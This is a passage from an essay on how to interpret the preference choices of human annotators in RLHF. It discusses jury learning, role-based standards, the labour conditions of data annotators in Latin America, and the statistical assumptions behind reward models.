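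Real examples of authority are hard to find. Coyne's clearest case is jury learning, a method published in 2022 that models each annotator separately and lets the person building the system decide whose judgments count and in what proportion. This makes an important decision visible, but the jury has very little authority of its own because the builder still picks its members.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and designing a procedure for each. For the fasting plan, doctors could judge the danger, and a representative panel could decide how much risk an adult may choose to take. The developer still has to weigh the results against each other, which Coyne acknowledges raises the same question of who should decide.

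### The standards of a role

A person who hates horror films can still recognise a good one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think annotators usually judge responses in this way, by their "goodness-of-a-kind". An annotator who picks the better answer to a request about fasting is judging which is better as an assistant's answer, not which she would enjoy more or which would make the world better overall.

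They conclude that RLHF already trains models on the standards of a role, and that developers describe it badly. On this view, the annotator's choice is data about a standard, such as harmlessness, that the model should follow. This fits datasets with detailed guidelines very well, but it fits Arena less well because visitors there can vote for whatever they like.

Their deeper objection to treating preferences as the target is that "preference" is a thin concept, meaning only that one option ranks above another. Words such as "honest", "kind" and "healthy" are thick, because they describe something as well as praising or criticising it. An annotator who rejects the fasting plan may think it unhealthy, irresponsible or just badly written. Given her reason, a model can predict much better what she would say about a plan for a three-day hike.

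Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a choice in three steps. The person evaluates each answer by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides. She might rate the fasting plan high on usefulness and low on safety, and conclude that safety matters more for this user. RLHF normally records only the decision. A developer who recorded the first two steps could reuse the annotator's view of safety in a case where she would weigh it differently.

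Sometimes the second step fails. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks poverty and moving to a rich one with no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, an extra $10 a month in one country would settle the matter, and it wouldn't. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this kind of judgment. If annotators who felt this way had to choose and their choices split evenly, the two options would get the same score, and a model trained on those scores would treat the extra $10 as decisive.

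According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant would help a user choosing between countries to understand the choice, and would leave the decision to her rather than pretend to know which one she should pick. They also expect it to admit uncertainty about what she wants, to respect her values even when they conflict with her immediate request, and to refuse to help her harm others. The assistant still has to learn her individual preferences, but that is a separate task from learning how to help.

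They accept single scores for some narrow tasks, but doubt that a reward model's scores will carry over to a different task, or to an assistant that helps the same person for years. People planning a holiday can usually trade time against comfort, and people checking mathematics homework know how much correctness matters compared with brevity. A reward model can summarise the standards for narrow tasks like these reasonably well.

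One of their examples shows how much can depend on the question a developer asks. A developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may accurately record what they would enjoy, but they leave out the copyright holders. A developer who wants to know what the model should do might give copyright holders a veto, which would make no sense for measuring enjoyment.

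*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects a choice and don't include the reasons behind it. Economists have tried to filter preferences, for example by leaving out choices made under addiction, but to decide which choices to leave out, they need a standard that the choices themselves don't contain. Similarly, a developer who corrects for length has already decided that annotators shouldn't favour an answer for being long.

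That last point is hard to answer, but the alternative has a practical weakness. Somebody has to say what a good assistant does, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. Developers would then train models on human judgments of how well answers meet them. Those judgments will also come from people who get tired, misread words and overlook factual errors. Asking annotators to apply a standard for good assistants wouldn't make them any better at checking facts, such as a drug dose.

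### The client's categories

The roles described so far rest on the assumption that developers and annotators can agree on a job. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) examines what happens when annotators depend on developers for a living. Miceli and Posada analyzed 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews, and observed work on three platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, and one relied on the income to pay for insulin.

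They conclude that the resulting labels record the client's categories. A machine learning engineer in Germany told them that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines", and that the guidelines came from what the company's customers wanted. In the bathroom-scale view, noise is an annotator's failure to report her own preference, but here it covers accurate reports from annotators who disagree with the client.

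For example, one task asked workers to sort faces into a list of racial groups designed for the United States, which made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. In another, a worker judging hate speech said the client wouldn't count a call to kick out Latinos as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. He knew the platform would mark his own reading as wrong.

The power to impose the categories on workers was often explicit. One document said that the client valued workers' "individual opinion", then warned that it would ban anyone who gave low-quality responses and withhold their pay. Workers who lost access to their platform accounts could also lose money they had already earned. A trainer told one worker to think like a machine instead of a human.

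The platforms' quality checks make this especially relevant to RLHF. The platforms showed workers the same item again and treated a different answer as spam. They also compared workers' answers with existing labels and, according to interviews and earlier observations, with the most common answer from other workers. Workers responded by writing guides to help each other stay close to the majority.

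High test-retest consistency and high agreement could therefore come from annotators trying to keep their jobs. An annotator who remembers that the client dislikes hedging can reject hedged answers every time, whatever she thinks of them. Neither statistic can show that she has a stable preference if she would lose pay for changing her mind. A developer who wants to measure consistency should tell annotators that the repeated items won't affect their pay.

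Miceli and Posada mostly studied classification, image labelling and data collection. In one of their examples, workers chose the better of two lists of search suggestions, but none of the work was RLHF. Some RLHF data was also collected quite differently. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" meant, and PRISM's annotators received no guidelines on quality, so the client's categories can't explain everything in those choices.

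Following a client's categories can also be right. The worker whose trainer told her to think like a machine was labelling street scenes for self-driving cars, and had to mark police cars separately from ordinary ones. Using her own definition of a police car would have helped nobody. The objection is stronger for hate speech, where the workers knew something the client didn't and had no way to pass it on.

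### Which reading fits which task

These readings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Noisy measurement and construction are claims about what happens in the annotator's mind. Coyne and Zhi-Xuan are mainly concerned with what developers should use her choice for, while Miceli and Posada describe the working relationship that produced it. A single choice can be an honest judgment that the annotator formed on the spot, under a client's definition of harm, and that a company uses to extend its policy.

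Noisy measurement works well for factual accuracy if the developer stops treating it as a measurement of preference. The right dose of a drug doesn't depend on how anyone words the question. Pharmacists can make mistakes about it, and combining several independent opinions should reduce them. Coyne would treat their judgments as evidence. On any sensible account, a good assistant should give the right dose, whether or not the pharmacists prefer that answer.

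Tone is harder to classify. Many people have lasting tastes in how others speak to them, which a developer could measure with repeated comparisons. Coyne instead leaves the decision mainly to the designers, because the product is theirs and there is no fact about whether it should sound excited or neutral. That seems reasonable for the default tone. Once a user has asked for something different, her own taste is a better guide than the designers' or the average annotator's. However, the PRISM-X experiment suggests that models don't yet learn much about individuals from ratings.

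Treating feedback as a noisy measurement of preferences works least well for contested values. People may have no settled view or may understand the question differently, and they may still disagree after both problems are fixed. That remaining disagreement isn't measurement error, however much data is collected. Coyne would give such questions to a representative group, while Zhi-Xuan would have the people affected agree on standards for the assistant.

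If people form their preferences only when asked, that is much less of a problem when they act as a representative group than when the aim is to measure their preferences. Jurors are supposed to form their opinion of a defendant by hearing evidence and arguing with each other, and the court treats the result as legitimate. Similarly, people with no prior view on griefbots or fasting plans could decide what an assistant should say about them. But they would need time, information and the freedom to disagree with the company, and they would not get these from three minutes alone with two answers and a warning about low-quality work.

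One of Coyne's examples shows how easily the categories overlap. He has representatives decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, although he accepts that the question has a factual answer. The group could legitimately decide whether the assistant discusses elections, but its vote couldn't make a false answer true. If a developer asked annotators to choose between a correct answer and a refusal to answer, each choice would mix accuracy with policy, and the developer couldn't separate the two afterwards.

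### What the formula assumes about people

The mathematics of RLHF requires fewer assumptions about people than its vocabulary suggests. The number required depends on how the developer uses the scores.

| Claim | To fit the scores | To predict new choices | To say that the model gives people what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each row has a chosen answer and a rejected one | Needed | Needed | Needed |
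| New annotators, answers and instructions resemble the old ones | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Annotators chose what they wanted, not what a rule required | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Annotators hold the preference outside the task, or would hold it on reflection | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Nothing in the left-hand column describes anyone's mental state. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states the Bradley-Terry assumption only in terms of how often annotators make each choice, and training produces scores even when the choices violate the assumption.

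Prediction requires some stability, but the pool of annotators can be stable even when its members aren't. If every annotator chose by tossing a biased coin that landed on the warm answer 73% of the time, a developer could predict very well how often annotators would choose the warm answer tomorrow, even though none of them had a preference. Insurance companies similarly predict the number of car accidents without assuming that accidents reflect drivers' preferences.

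Reinforcement learning then adds an assumption that isn't in the formula. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists it as the assumption that a higher reward means better behaviour. An algorithm can raise the reward whether or not this is true. A developer who relies on it is judging what the model should do, and has to defend that judgment with something besides the annotators' choices, such as the quality of the guidelines, the annotators' expertise or their right to decide.

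The vocabulary makes that judgment easy to miss. "Reward" comes from experiments on animal learning, where it meant something the animal responded to. In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a situation is an estimate of the reward still to come and has nothing to do with moral values, as the same paper points out. If developers called the reward model's output a "choice score", every equation in RLHF would stay the same, but they would have to explain why an answer that annotators are likely to choose is also a good answer to give.
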